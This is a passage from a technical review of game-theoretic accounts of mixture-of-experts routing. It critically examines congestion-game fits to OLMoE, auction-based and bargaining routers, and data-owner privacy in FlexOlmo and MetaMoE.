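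Mouzouni links the congestion term to the Switch Transformer's balancing loss by setting γ = αN, where N is the number of experts and α is the weight of the loss. The two correspond most closely in their gradients. The balancing loss's gradient for expert i is αN times the expert's load, which has the same form as the congestion cost of one token. For OLMoE, with α = 0.01 and 64 experts, γ would be 0.64.

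### Three phases in OLMoE

Mouzouni fitted the game to 20 checkpoints of OLMoE, copies of the model saved during training. An expert's average router score serves as its quality. The fitted γ is the value at which the equilibrium formula best reproduces the measured loads. The table gives averages over the 16 layers.

| Training step | Fitted γ | Gap between best and worst quality | Routing entropy (1 = perfectly even) |
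|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13.7 | 4.10 | 0.923 |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | 36 to 39 | 2.7 to 3.0 | 0.970 to 0.974 |
| 100,000 to 400,000 | 24 to 28 | 2.2 to 2.4 | 0.970 to 0.980 |
| 750,000 | 15.9 | 2.19 | 0.979 |
| Final model | 8.5 | 2.24 | 0.974 |

Mouzouni calls the phases surge, stabilization and relaxation. On this account, the router first learns to spread the load, then holds the balance steady while the experts specialize, and finally gives up some balance to send tokens to better experts.

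The text sample is very small. Each checkpoint processed 50 texts totaling 673 tokens, so the average expert in a layer received about 84 tokens. Five of the points around the peak come from only 20 texts and have no confidence intervals. At the points with intervals, the rise and fall are still larger than the sampling error. For example, the 95 percent interval is 33.1 to 38.9 at step 35,000 and 6.7 to 11.4 in the final model.

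The layers also differ widely from the average. Twelve of the 16 show the early surge and ten show the late decline. In the final model, the fitted coefficient is practically zero in six layers. The values in Mouzouni's separate breakdown of the final model by layer average about 18, more than twice the 8.5 in the main series, so the exact level is uncertain.

A more basic problem is that the fit can return a positive γ even when congestion has no effect on routing. Suppose a top-1 router scores expert A four points above B on 58 percent of the tokens and about 3.1 points below B on the rest. A's average advantage is one point, and its load is 58 percent. These numbers match the example above, so the fit gives γ = 4, although the router sent each token to the expert with the higher score. A rising γ could therefore mean that the highest-scoring expert has come to vary more from token to token.

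Mouzouni acknowledges that the quality estimates come from the same router whose loads the model explains. He argues that this cannot create a trend, because the method is identical at every checkpoint. Three other ways of averaging the scores gave similar curves, so the result does not depend much on the choice of average. However, all four methods reduce a varied set of tokens to one number per expert.

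The congestion term is also small compared with the differences in quality. With 64 experts, the average load is 1/64, so at γ = 8.5 the congestion penalty for choosing an expert with twice the average load is only 0.13 higher than for one with the average load. The gap between the best and worst quality is 2.24.

A second model, OpenMoE-8B, which has 32 experts per layer and uses two per token, showed only part of the pattern. Mouzouni examined six checkpoints with 30 texts each. The fitted γ was zero for the first 600 billion of 1.1 trillion training tokens, then rose to 35.6 and ended at 27.3. OpenMoE therefore had a surge and the start of a decline, but no long plateau, and its final γ was not close to OLMoE's.

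The game predicts load barely better than a plain softmax of the average scores with an adjustable temperature. On new text, the absolute errors in the experts' loads added up to 0.199 for the game, 0.200 for the softmax, and 0.301 for the assumption that all loads are equal. When Mouzouni sorted the tokens into four clusters and let them interact through congestion, the error fell to 0.146, but four separate softmaxes without congestion reached 0.133. The improvement therefore came from accounting for differences between tokens. Mouzouni reports these results and claims value only for the trend over training and for the interpretation of the temperature.

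### Routers that compute an equilibrium

Sen's 2026 workshop paper, *Bridging Game Theory and Transformer Routing*, turns the same idea into a working router that selects experts by computing an equilibrium between quality and congestion. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the router's perplexity was 12.4 percent lower than a Switch router's, but it used 1.65 times as much compute. A version that sends each token to one expert had 2.7 percent lower perplexity than the Switch router with the same inference compute.

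Perplexity hardly changed when Sen varied the congestion penalty over a 25-fold range. This makes an equilibrium router easy to tune, but it also casts doubt on whether the strength of competition between tokens explains the gain. Much of the larger advantage disappears when the router has to use the same amount of compute as Switch.

Computing an equilibrium by repeated response works reliably only if congestion is weak enough. In the two-expert example at γ = 4, an even split makes A the better choice, so the next round gives A 73 percent of the tokens. That makes A too crowded, and the next three rounds give it 30, 93 and 8 percent. Mouzouni proves that such swings die out whenever γ is less than twice the temperature. The load bias in DeepSeek-V3 can oscillate for a similar reason if its step is too large.

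### What a token could keep to itself

In the basic congestion game, a token's cost depends on the experts' qualities and loads, which are the same for all tokens, so no token has private information. In the version with four clusters, each cluster has its own list of qualities. Mouzouni calls the clusters "types", but they are not types in Harsanyi's sense, because the program derives them from scores that the router has already computed.

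The players' interests conflict in the congestion game, since each token would be better off if the others went elsewhere. This conflict has no clear counterpart in OLMoE, where a busy expert returns exactly the same output for a token as an idle one would, only later. Crowding can harm a token in the Switch Transformer, where a full expert drops it. Even there, the token does not choose its expert, have a payoff, or make a report that it could falsify. The congestion game describes how the router trades quality against load, and the potential function can describe the same trade-off without any players.

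### Experts that bid for batches

An auction is a more natural place to look for private information, because auctions are usually held when only the bidders know their costs. *MoB* (Mixture of Bidders; Vyas, 2025) replaces the router with an auction in which experts bid for batches of training data. It is meant for continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another without returning to earlier data. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when trained this way. A learned router can also forget which expert learned an old task and stop sending that task to it, even if the expert has forgotten nothing.

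For every batch, each expert submits a cost. The lowest bidder wins and is the only one to train on the batch. The payment rule is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which for a single item means that the winner receives the second-lowest bid. (The third name is that of Theodore Groves, who also worked on team theory with Radner.)

Suppose processing a batch costs expert A 2, expert B 3 and expert C 5, and that B and C bid their true costs. A's result depends on its bid as follows:

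| A's bid | Winner | Payment to A | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (the true cost) | A | 3 | 1 |
| 2.9 | A | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0 |

A cannot raise its payment by bidding more, because the payment depends on B's bid, and if A bids above B it loses the batch. B could win by bidding below 2, but it would then receive 2 for work that costs it 3. The same reasoning holds whatever the others bid, so every bidder does best by bidding its true cost. If winners received their own bids instead, A would gain by bidding 2.9.

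Each bid in MoB is a weighted sum of two numbers. The first is the expert's loss on the batch, computed with the correct labels. The second represents the old knowledge that training might damage. It is the total importance of the expert's weights, where each weight's importance is the average squared gradient of the log probability with respect to that weight. This measure comes from elastic weight consolidation, a method that resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

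The second number is the same for every batch until the program updates it at the end of a task, even though Vyas describes it as a reluctance to train on dissimilar data. It therefore acts as a fixed handicap for experts that have already learned a lot, much as DeepSeek's load bias adds the same amount to an expert's score for every token. Only the loss on the batch can show whether an expert suits that batch.

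### Five tasks for four experts

Vyas tested the method on Split-MNIST, which divides pictures of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The experts were four small image networks. The table gives averages over five runs. Forgetting measures the accuracy lost on earlier tasks, where 1 means a complete loss.

| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Several experts with a learned router | 19.5 percent | 0.993 |
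| One network, trained on each task in turn | 19.8 percent | 0.998 |
| One network with elastic weight consolidation | 28.0 percent | 0.858 |
| Several experts, batches assigned at random | 46.2 percent | 0.119 |
| Mixture of Bidders | 88.8 percent | 0.119 |

MoB improved on random assignment, the strongest baseline, by a factor of 1.9. The abstract gives the improvement over the strongest baseline as 4.5-fold, but that figure comes from the comparison with the learned router. Forgetting was the same for MoB and random assignment, so the auction's advantage comes from matching batches to experts, not from protecting old skills better.

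The matching could arise because an untrained expert has a lower loss on new digits than an expert trained on other digits, so it submits the lower bid and takes the new task. The results suggest that each expert chooses among all ten digits. An untrained expert that gives each digit a 10 percent probability has a loss of 2.3 nats. An expert that has learned only zeros and ones might give a picture of a seven a 0.1 percent chance of being a seven, for a loss of 6.9 nats. With five tasks and four experts, at least two tasks must share an expert. MoB exceeded 99 percent accuracy on three tasks, which leaves an average of about 73 percent for the other two.

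The learned router's failure is weaker evidence than Vyas suggests. Vyas attributes the failure to the router forgetting where to send old tasks, but accuracy would be the same if the experts had forgotten the tasks themselves. Testing each expert separately on the old digits could distinguish the two explanations.

Vyas also does not explain how the finished system chooses an expert for a new picture. A bid requires the correct label, which is available in training but not after that. If the test auction also used the labels, the reported accuracy would be too high.

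### Bids without a bidder

The proof that truthful bidding is optimal assumes that a bidder could state a different cost and would gain or lose by doing so. Nisan and Ronen's *Algorithmic mechanism design* introduced a framework for participants who act in their own interest and may not follow the algorithm, so payments are needed to make correct behaviour worthwhile for them.

The experts in MoB do not meet this condition. The program calculates every bid by the same formula, so no expert could submit a different number. Vyas defines a payment, but no step of the training procedure uses it. If the program paid winners their own bids, self-interested bidders would exaggerate their costs, but the bids, winners and trained weights in MoB would stay the same. The theorem is correct for rational bidders, but MoB's results depend only on the rule that the lowest bid wins.

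A fixed formula can still mismeasure an expert's ability, and the activation norm sometimes overstates it. A loss computed from the correct label is less likely to overstate ability, because an expert can lower it only by predicting the label better. This makes MoB's bids good measures of ability during training, whether or not the auction includes payments.

Giving the experts payoffs would create a new problem, because an expert might understate its cost for one batch to gain on later ones. The theorem covers only one batch at a time, and winning a batch changes an expert's later costs. In the example, B has a cost of 3 and could bid 1.9, win the batch, be paid A's bid of 2 and lose 1. If training on that batch lowered B's cost for similar batches to 1, B would win each of those at A's bid of 2 and gain 1 every time.

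Some learning systems do give their components payoffs. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), components bid at each step of a task to act next. The winner's payoff is the long-term value of its action minus the second-highest bid, and the losers get nothing. If the components value their actions correctly, truthful bidding produces the best policy for the whole system. The guarantee of truthfulness matters here because a different payment rule could change what the components learn to bid. But the components are in conflict because designers gave each one its own payoff, and the designers chose those payoffs to serve a common goal.

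### Other reasons for an auction

Engineers also use auctions among machines that have no rival interests. The robots in *Reactive Multi-agent Coordination using Auction-based Task Allocation and Behavior Trees* (2023) estimate their own costs for each task, and a central program uses these estimates to divide the work without full knowledge of every robot's state. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes a team of robots that often lost contact with one another in an underground exploration contest. The robots bid the reward they expected from a task, and any group still in contact could hold its own auction. In both cases a bid is a short summary of information that would be hard to collect in full, as in a team with limited communication.

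This argument partly applies to MoB. Unlike an ordinary router, the auction obtains the loss of every expert, including those it rejects, but only by running all of them on every batch. In a layer like OLMoE's, that would mean running 64 experts instead of eight. The robots bid to save communication, but MoB's experts sit in one program that could read all their weights anyway.

Vyas gives two further reasons. First, the rule that the lowest bid wins has no trained weights, so training on a new task cannot erase it, although the bids can still drift as the experts change. Second, an engineer can easily inspect the decisions by comparing the bids and checking whether an expert lost because its loss was high or its handicap was large. Both advantages would remain if Vyas called the bids scores and removed the payment.

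### Experts that yield

Bargaining models also make experts the players. In John Nash's 1950 theory, parties accept only agreements that leave them no worse off than having no deal, and they choose the one that maximizes the product of their gains. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* uses this theory to set the weights for merging several experts into one.

*Nash Bargaining for Gate-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2026 workshop paper by Agarap, Benavides and Venturina, uses Nash bargaining in place of a router. The experts share the early layers of an image network, and an added loss trains each expert to suppress its own output when it would worsen the joint prediction. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the model reached 89.9 percent accuracy, compared with 89.7 for a single dense network and 90.4 for a mixture with a router. These differences are within the variation between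 runs. The clearer benefit was less interference between experts, with the accuracy lost to interference falling from 25.1 percentage points in an earlier kind of ensemble to 2.5.

An expert in this model can withhold an output it would otherwise have added. Agarap and colleagues train it to do this when its contribution would harm the shared result, so it acts like a member of a team rather than a negotiator, who refuses a deal to protect their own payoff.

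### Competition for training data

The closest thing to a real conflict inside a training procedure is competition among experts for shares of the data. In *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026) used seven adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to one frozen language model. They placed each prompt and each adapter at a point in a space with seven dimensions, such as privacy and attempted jailbreaks. An adapter's influence on a prompt falls with the distance between them, and its share of the prompt is its influence divided by the total influence of all the adapters.

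Suppose the map has one dimension, adapter A is at 0, adapter B is at 1, and influence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a prompt at 0.25, A's influence is 0.88 and B's is 0.32, so A's share is 73 percent and B's is 27 percent. The shares determine how strongly each adapter trains on the prompt and, later, which adapter answers similar prompts.

Each position moves in the direction that increases its own average share over all prompts. The shares add up to 1, so one position can gain only if others lose. When influence reaches far, all positions can stay together near the centre of the data. When it is narrow enough, this competition separates the experts, because a position that moves away from the others gains more share on outlying prompts than it loses on central ones. With seven players and bell-shaped influence on a one-dimensional map, the positions separate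 when the influence curve's standard deviation falls below about 0.91 times that of the data. Two players never separate, which is why two ice-cream sellers on a beach may both end up in the middle.

In the main tests, the adapter with the largest share of a prompt also had the lowest loss on it about 90 percent of the time. Shuffling the shares among prompts reduced this to 15 percent. Some agreement is to be expected, because each adapter had trained hardest on the region where its share was largest. Almost half of the training records also contained only a prompt, with no answer, so an adapter could do well by learning the wording typical of one source.

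The game itself seems to contribute little to the result. Positions from soft k-means, an ordinary clustering method, worked equally well, with a difference of 0.006 nats and a standard deviation of 0.007. The best router trained jointly with its experts came within 0.0035 nats of the game's mixture and needed about a seventh of the training computation. The fixed map does let engineers trace a fault. Lovett and colleagues found that 94 percent of the prompts in a test of harmful requests went to one adapter. Retraining that adapter alone cut the attacks' success rate from 51 to 2 percent.

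The positions have separate and directly opposed objectives, which no expert in OLMoE has. The adapters train to reduce an ordinary prediction loss, so the conflict is only over their positions on the map. As in chess, there is no private information, because the program computes every share from the full list of positions and prompts. A team can have the reverse, with shared interests but information scattered among its members. Truthful auctions are useful only when a system has both opposed interests and private information, and none of these routing models has both.

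## FlexOlmo: experts trained on data the others never saw

When different organizations train the experts, they may have private information and separate interests. A hospital may have records that it cannot legally send elsewhere, and a publisher may want to keep its archive away from competitors. FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is meant for such cases. Each data owner trains one expert on its own machines and shares the expert but not the data (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025, *FLEXOLMO*). People therefore divide the data among the experts before any router acts.

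Ai2's July 2025 announcement, *Introducing FlexOlmo*, lists why data owners are reluctant to contribute to ordinary training. They cannot withdraw their data from a finished model, control who uses it or get credit for it, and the data loses much of its value to them once others have a copy.

### Training one expert per owner

FlexOlmo starts from a public model, a dense network with 7 billion parameters that Shi and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each owner then adds an expert in four steps:

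1. The owner copies the public model and gives every layer two experts, both of them copies of the layer's original feed-forward network.
2. The owner freezes one of the two, the public expert, together with the attention layers.
3. The owner trains the other expert on its own data, for 50 billion tokens in the main experiments.
4. The owner hands over the trained expert and its router row.

Merging the experts means placing them side by side in each layer and stacking their router rows into one matrix W, which requires no access to the combined data.

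The router row begins as a summary of the owner's dataset. The owner takes 1,000 documents, turns each into a vector with an existing model called GritLM-7B, and averages the vectors:

rᵢ = (1/|Sᵢ|) Σ E(d)

Here Sᵢ is the sample of documents and E(d) is the vector for document d. Training then adjusts this row along with the expert, while the public expert's row stays fixed. When Shi and colleagues started from random rows instead, the trained rows ended up very similar, which made routing among the merged experts harder.

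### Why the public expert stays frozen

If every owner also trained the attention layers, each expert would fit its owner's version of them, but the merged model can have only one version. FlexOlmo freezes these layers and the public expert, so all the new experts learn to work with the same frozen components, even though they never run together during training.

The frozen router row likewise keeps the scores comparable. Suppose that on some token the public expert scores 2, A scores 3 and B scores 5. The merged router ranks B first, which is reasonable because B has the larger lead over the public expert. If A's owner could train the public row too, training could add 10 to both scores without changing anything in the owner's two-expert model, where only the difference between the scores matters. But in the merged model A would then score 13 and beat B, although its lead over the public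 expert in its owner's model is still 1.

A's row was trained to distinguish its owner's text from public web text, but not from B's text, so the scores are not fully comparable even with a common reference point. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias to each private expert's score, so that an expert wins only on text that clearly resembles its own data. With a bias of −1.5, A's score in the example falls to 1.5, below the public expert's, while B still wins with 3.5.

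FlexOlmo also tests a way to tune the merged router without private text. Each owner trains a small classifier to distinguish its own documents from public ones, then uses it to select the public documents that look most like its own. These documents stand in for the private data when the router rows are tuned together.

In a test with three private datasets (mathematics, code and educational text), the complete method averaged 47.8 over 24 tasks. The average fell to 46.7 without the router tuning, and to 45.8 when the bias was also removed. Without the coordinated training it was 38.8, slightly above the public model's 36.9. Freezing the attention layers and the public expert during training therefore matters far more than the refinements to the router, although this comparison does not separate the effects of the two frozen parts.

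The frozen layers can also prevent an expert from learning. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applied the approach to later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and use software tools. When Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues froze all shared layers, their tool-use expert scored 20.3, about the same as a model without such training. It scored 46.4 once they also trained the layers that represent new tokens. For reinforcement learning, they had to unfreeze the attention layers as well, and they averaged the resulting versions when merging. They then trained the router on samples from every domain.

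Both changes weaken the separation between owners. Router training now requires some of each owner's text, and the averaged layers retain some influence from every dataset, so removing an expert no longer removes all of its data's influence. Upgrading the public model also means retraining every expert, as Morrison and colleagues note. *FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps FlexOlmo's router design but lets owners contribute low-rank experts, which have far fewer parameters.

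### Seven simulated owners

In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues acted as all the data owners themselves rather than working with outside organizations. They used seven datasets chosen to resemble data that owners might keep closed: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit discussions. They filtered news and creative writing out of the public web text so that the public model would not learn from those collections.

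The merged model has eight experts per layer and runs four of them on each token. Each private expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters to the original 7 billion, for a total of 37 billion, of which 20 billion are active. The table compares the merged model with the models it came from and with Branch-Train-Merge (BTM), which runs separately trained models and averages their predictions. The average scores cover 31 tasks, and higher is better.

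| | Average | Mathematics | News writing | Poetry | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 1.1 |
| Model trained on the matching dataset | – | 53.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| BTM, best two models per input | 47.6 | 23.1 | 73.6 | 54.4 | 24.0 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 51.3 | 52.1 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 18.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 17.2 |

Each of the seven individually trained models had a lower average score than the public model, because training on one kind of text damaged its other skills. The merged model kept most of the gains and avoided most of this damage, but at mathematics, poetry and code it was worse than the specialist trained for each.

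The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 41 percent over the public model, but the averages in the tables give 24 percent for the seven-owner model and 30 percent for the three-owner one. FlexOlmo also uses nearly three times as many active parameters as the public model, so the improvement requires more computation at run time.

Shi and colleagues compared the smaller, three-owner version with an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together, starting from the same public model.

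| Model | Average over 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Average of all models' weights, weighted for each input | 42.2 |
| BTM | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 |

Joint training uses about twice as much compute per token, so matching the compute meant halving the data. FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher in that comparison, a small margin for a test with 100 questions per subtask and no reported margin of error. When joint training used all the data, it scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo. FlexOlmo thus achieved about three quarters of the improvement over the public model that joint training achieved with all the data. Ai2 describes this as very close to training on the combined data, which is somewhat generous.

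Another baseline, Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), scored 40.0, but it was at a disadvantage because it normally trains the merged model on everyone's data and here could use only public text. When Morrison and colleagues gave BTX's router samples from every domain, BTX came within 2.4 points of their own method.

### Taking an expert out

To withdraw an owner's data, an operator deletes the owner's expert and its router row. When Shi and colleagues did this with the news expert, the score for news writing fell and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

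Deleting an expert from a jointly trained model can show what depends on it, but doesn't remove what the rest of the model learned from the same data. In FlexOlmo, the other experts and the attention layers never trained on the news collection, so deleting the news expert removes everything the model learned from that collection. The optional router tuning is a small exception, because it adjusts all the router's rows on public documents, some of which the news owner selected for their resemblance to private ones. The remaining rows could keep a slight trace of that selection unless the operator tunes them again without those documents.

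A withdrawal matters less if others can supply the same skill. On mathematics, the mathematics model scored 53.1, while the best model trained on any of the other datasets scored 13.6. On code, the mathematics model scored 15.8, not far below the code model's 21.0. The public model was already nearly as good at news writing as the news model. Data that only one owner holds may therefore teach a skill that other models also have, so the owner of the mathematics data could probably demand more in a negotiation than the owner of the news archive.

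### Private text in shared weights

A model can memorize parts of its training text, so documents can leak even if their owner never shares them. Shi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset. They gave the model 32 tokens from each document and had it write ten continuations. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original.

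The public model, which had never trained on these documents, reproduced 0.1 percent of them, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation. A dense model trained on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6 percent, and FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7 percent. When tested on a model that had trained on a small dataset 100 times, the attack extracted 60 percent.

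The rate of 0.7 percent is low, but not an upper limit on what the expert could reveal. Anyone with the weights can change the router to give the mathematics expert more influence, which might bring the rate closer to that of the dense model. A different attack might also extract more. Shi and colleagues call their rates a likely upper bound for the other datasets because the mathematics data were the smallest and therefore repeated most often, but their table lists fewer tokens for Reddit (9.9 billion) than for mathematics (20.3 billion). For sensitive data they recommend differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one document can affect the weights. Each data owner can decide separately whether to use it.

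### What the router row reveals

An owner also shares the router row, which starts as an average of vectors from private documents. That average could reveal the dataset's general subject, for example that a hospital's records mostly concern cancer, even if it reveals no single record.

Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, try to reduce this leak. Their method also trains experts separately from a shared starting model, but it computes each row from private and public examples together. With N private examples and m public proxies, the row starts as

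e = N/(N + m) · μ_private + m/(N + m) · μ_proxy

where the two μ's are the average vectors of the private and the proxy examples. Someone who knows e, m and the proxies still cannot calculate μ_private exactly without knowing N, which the owner does not disclose. Jiang and colleagues also prove that replacing one private example changes the row by at most 2B/(N + m), where B is the greatest possible length of an example's vector.

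Mixing in proxies hides a large private dataset much less effectively than a small one. Suppose that, in one coordinate, the private average is 1 and the proxy average is 0. With 9,500 private examples and 500 proxies, the row's value is 0.95. An observer who can only guess that N lies between 5,000 and 20,000 can still conclude that the private average is between 0.97 and 1.05. With only 100 private examples and the same 500 proxies, the value is 0.17, and an observer who guesses that N lies between 50 and 200 can only narrow the private average to between 0.58 and 1.83.

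The bound on the effect of a single example also assumes that the network computing the vectors stays the same. In MetaMoE this network includes the owner's newly trained expert layers, so replacing a private example could change the network too. The list of proxies may also leak private information, because the owner selects them with a classifier trained on its private data. The choice can reveal what those data are like, although Jiang and colleagues argue that the list contains no private information because all the proxies are public. FlexOlmo's optional router tuning has the same weakness.

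Jiang and colleagues claim that their method reveals strictly less than FlexOlmo does, but their proof treats FlexOlmo's row as the plain average of the private data. The row that a FlexOlmo owner shares has since been trained together with the expert, which might hide the average or add other information about the data. The proof covers neither possibility. It also leaves out the expert's weights, which owners share under both methods and which far outnumber the values in a row.

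MetaMoE chooses proxies that resemble the private data and differ from one another, and trains each expert partly on its own proxies. In the developers' tests, each with three owners, it was 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points more accurate than their version of FlexOlmo. Averaging the models' weights was also more accurate than FlexOlmo in both language tests. These tests used light training on three similar collections of commonsense questions, so the models' weights probably stayed close enough to average well, unlike those of the models trained on 50 billion tokens each.

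The higher accuracy may make withdrawal less complete. MetaMoE ends by training the merged experts together on everyone's proxies, the public examples each owner selected. If one owner's expert is later deleted, the remaining experts have still learned from that owner's selections.

### The owner as the player

A FlexOlmo data owner has private information about its documents in the full game-theoretic sense, because it can act on what it knows. It can refuse to train an expert, leave its most valuable documents out of the training data, or withdraw the expert later. Someone who receives only the trained weights would have trouble telling whether the owner left anything out.

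Data owners can have common interests. For example, several hospitals might want a better shared model but be legally barred from exchanging records. They form a team with limited communication. Competing publishers, however, might each want to benefit from the others' experts while contributing as little as possible.

Ai2 says that owners can receive attribution whenever the model uses their data. If attribution brought payment, it could create a further conflict, because an owner would gain from attracting more tokens and also supplies the row that determines its expert's scores. In the earlier example, A's score was 3 and B's was 5. Doubling A's row would raise its score to 6, so the token would go to A even though A was no better at processing it. An expert with an inflated activation norm affects routing in the same way, but here the owner can cause the effect and may have a reason to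 do so.

The experiments do not test such behaviour, because in each study one research team trained all the experts and wanted the merged model to succeed. The privacy analysis in MetaMoE considers a curious server that follows the rules, not an owner who submits a misleading row. A system with real competitors would need checks on the submitted experts, or payments that make honesty worthwhile. Truthful auctions had no real bidders inside a mixture-of-experts layer, but they could be useful here, with the owners as bidders.

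### What remains after the merge

Once the owner hands over an expert, the operator can inspect its weights and run it on any input. The documents may remain private, except for what an attacker can extract, but the skill the expert learned from them does not. The expert is now a fixed function, like the experts in OLMoE, so its former owner cannot make it return worse answers to protect their own interests.

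Merging also weakens the owner's power to withhold the expert. Before the merge, the owner can decline to share it. Afterwards, Ai2 says, owners can deactivate their data at any time, but whoever operates the model must cooperate to delete the expert from it. Ai2 has published the weights of its FlexOlmo model, and anyone who downloads them can keep using the experts in their own copy. Removing an expert is technically simple, but owners need contracts or restricted access to make the removal binding.

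At run time the router no longer separates experts by owner. It sends every token to four of the eight experts, at least three of them private, so an expert trained only on news can help process a mathematics problem. Shi and colleagues found that mathematical text tends to activate the mathematics expert, but that the public expert is also often active and the combination varies from layer to layer.

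OLMoE's router also divides the training data among experts, so an expert may have learned from text that few others processed. But the same developers hold all the text and weights, and the attention layers learn from every token. OLMoE's experts don't belong to separate data owners, such as hospitals or publishers, that have reasons to withhold their documents.
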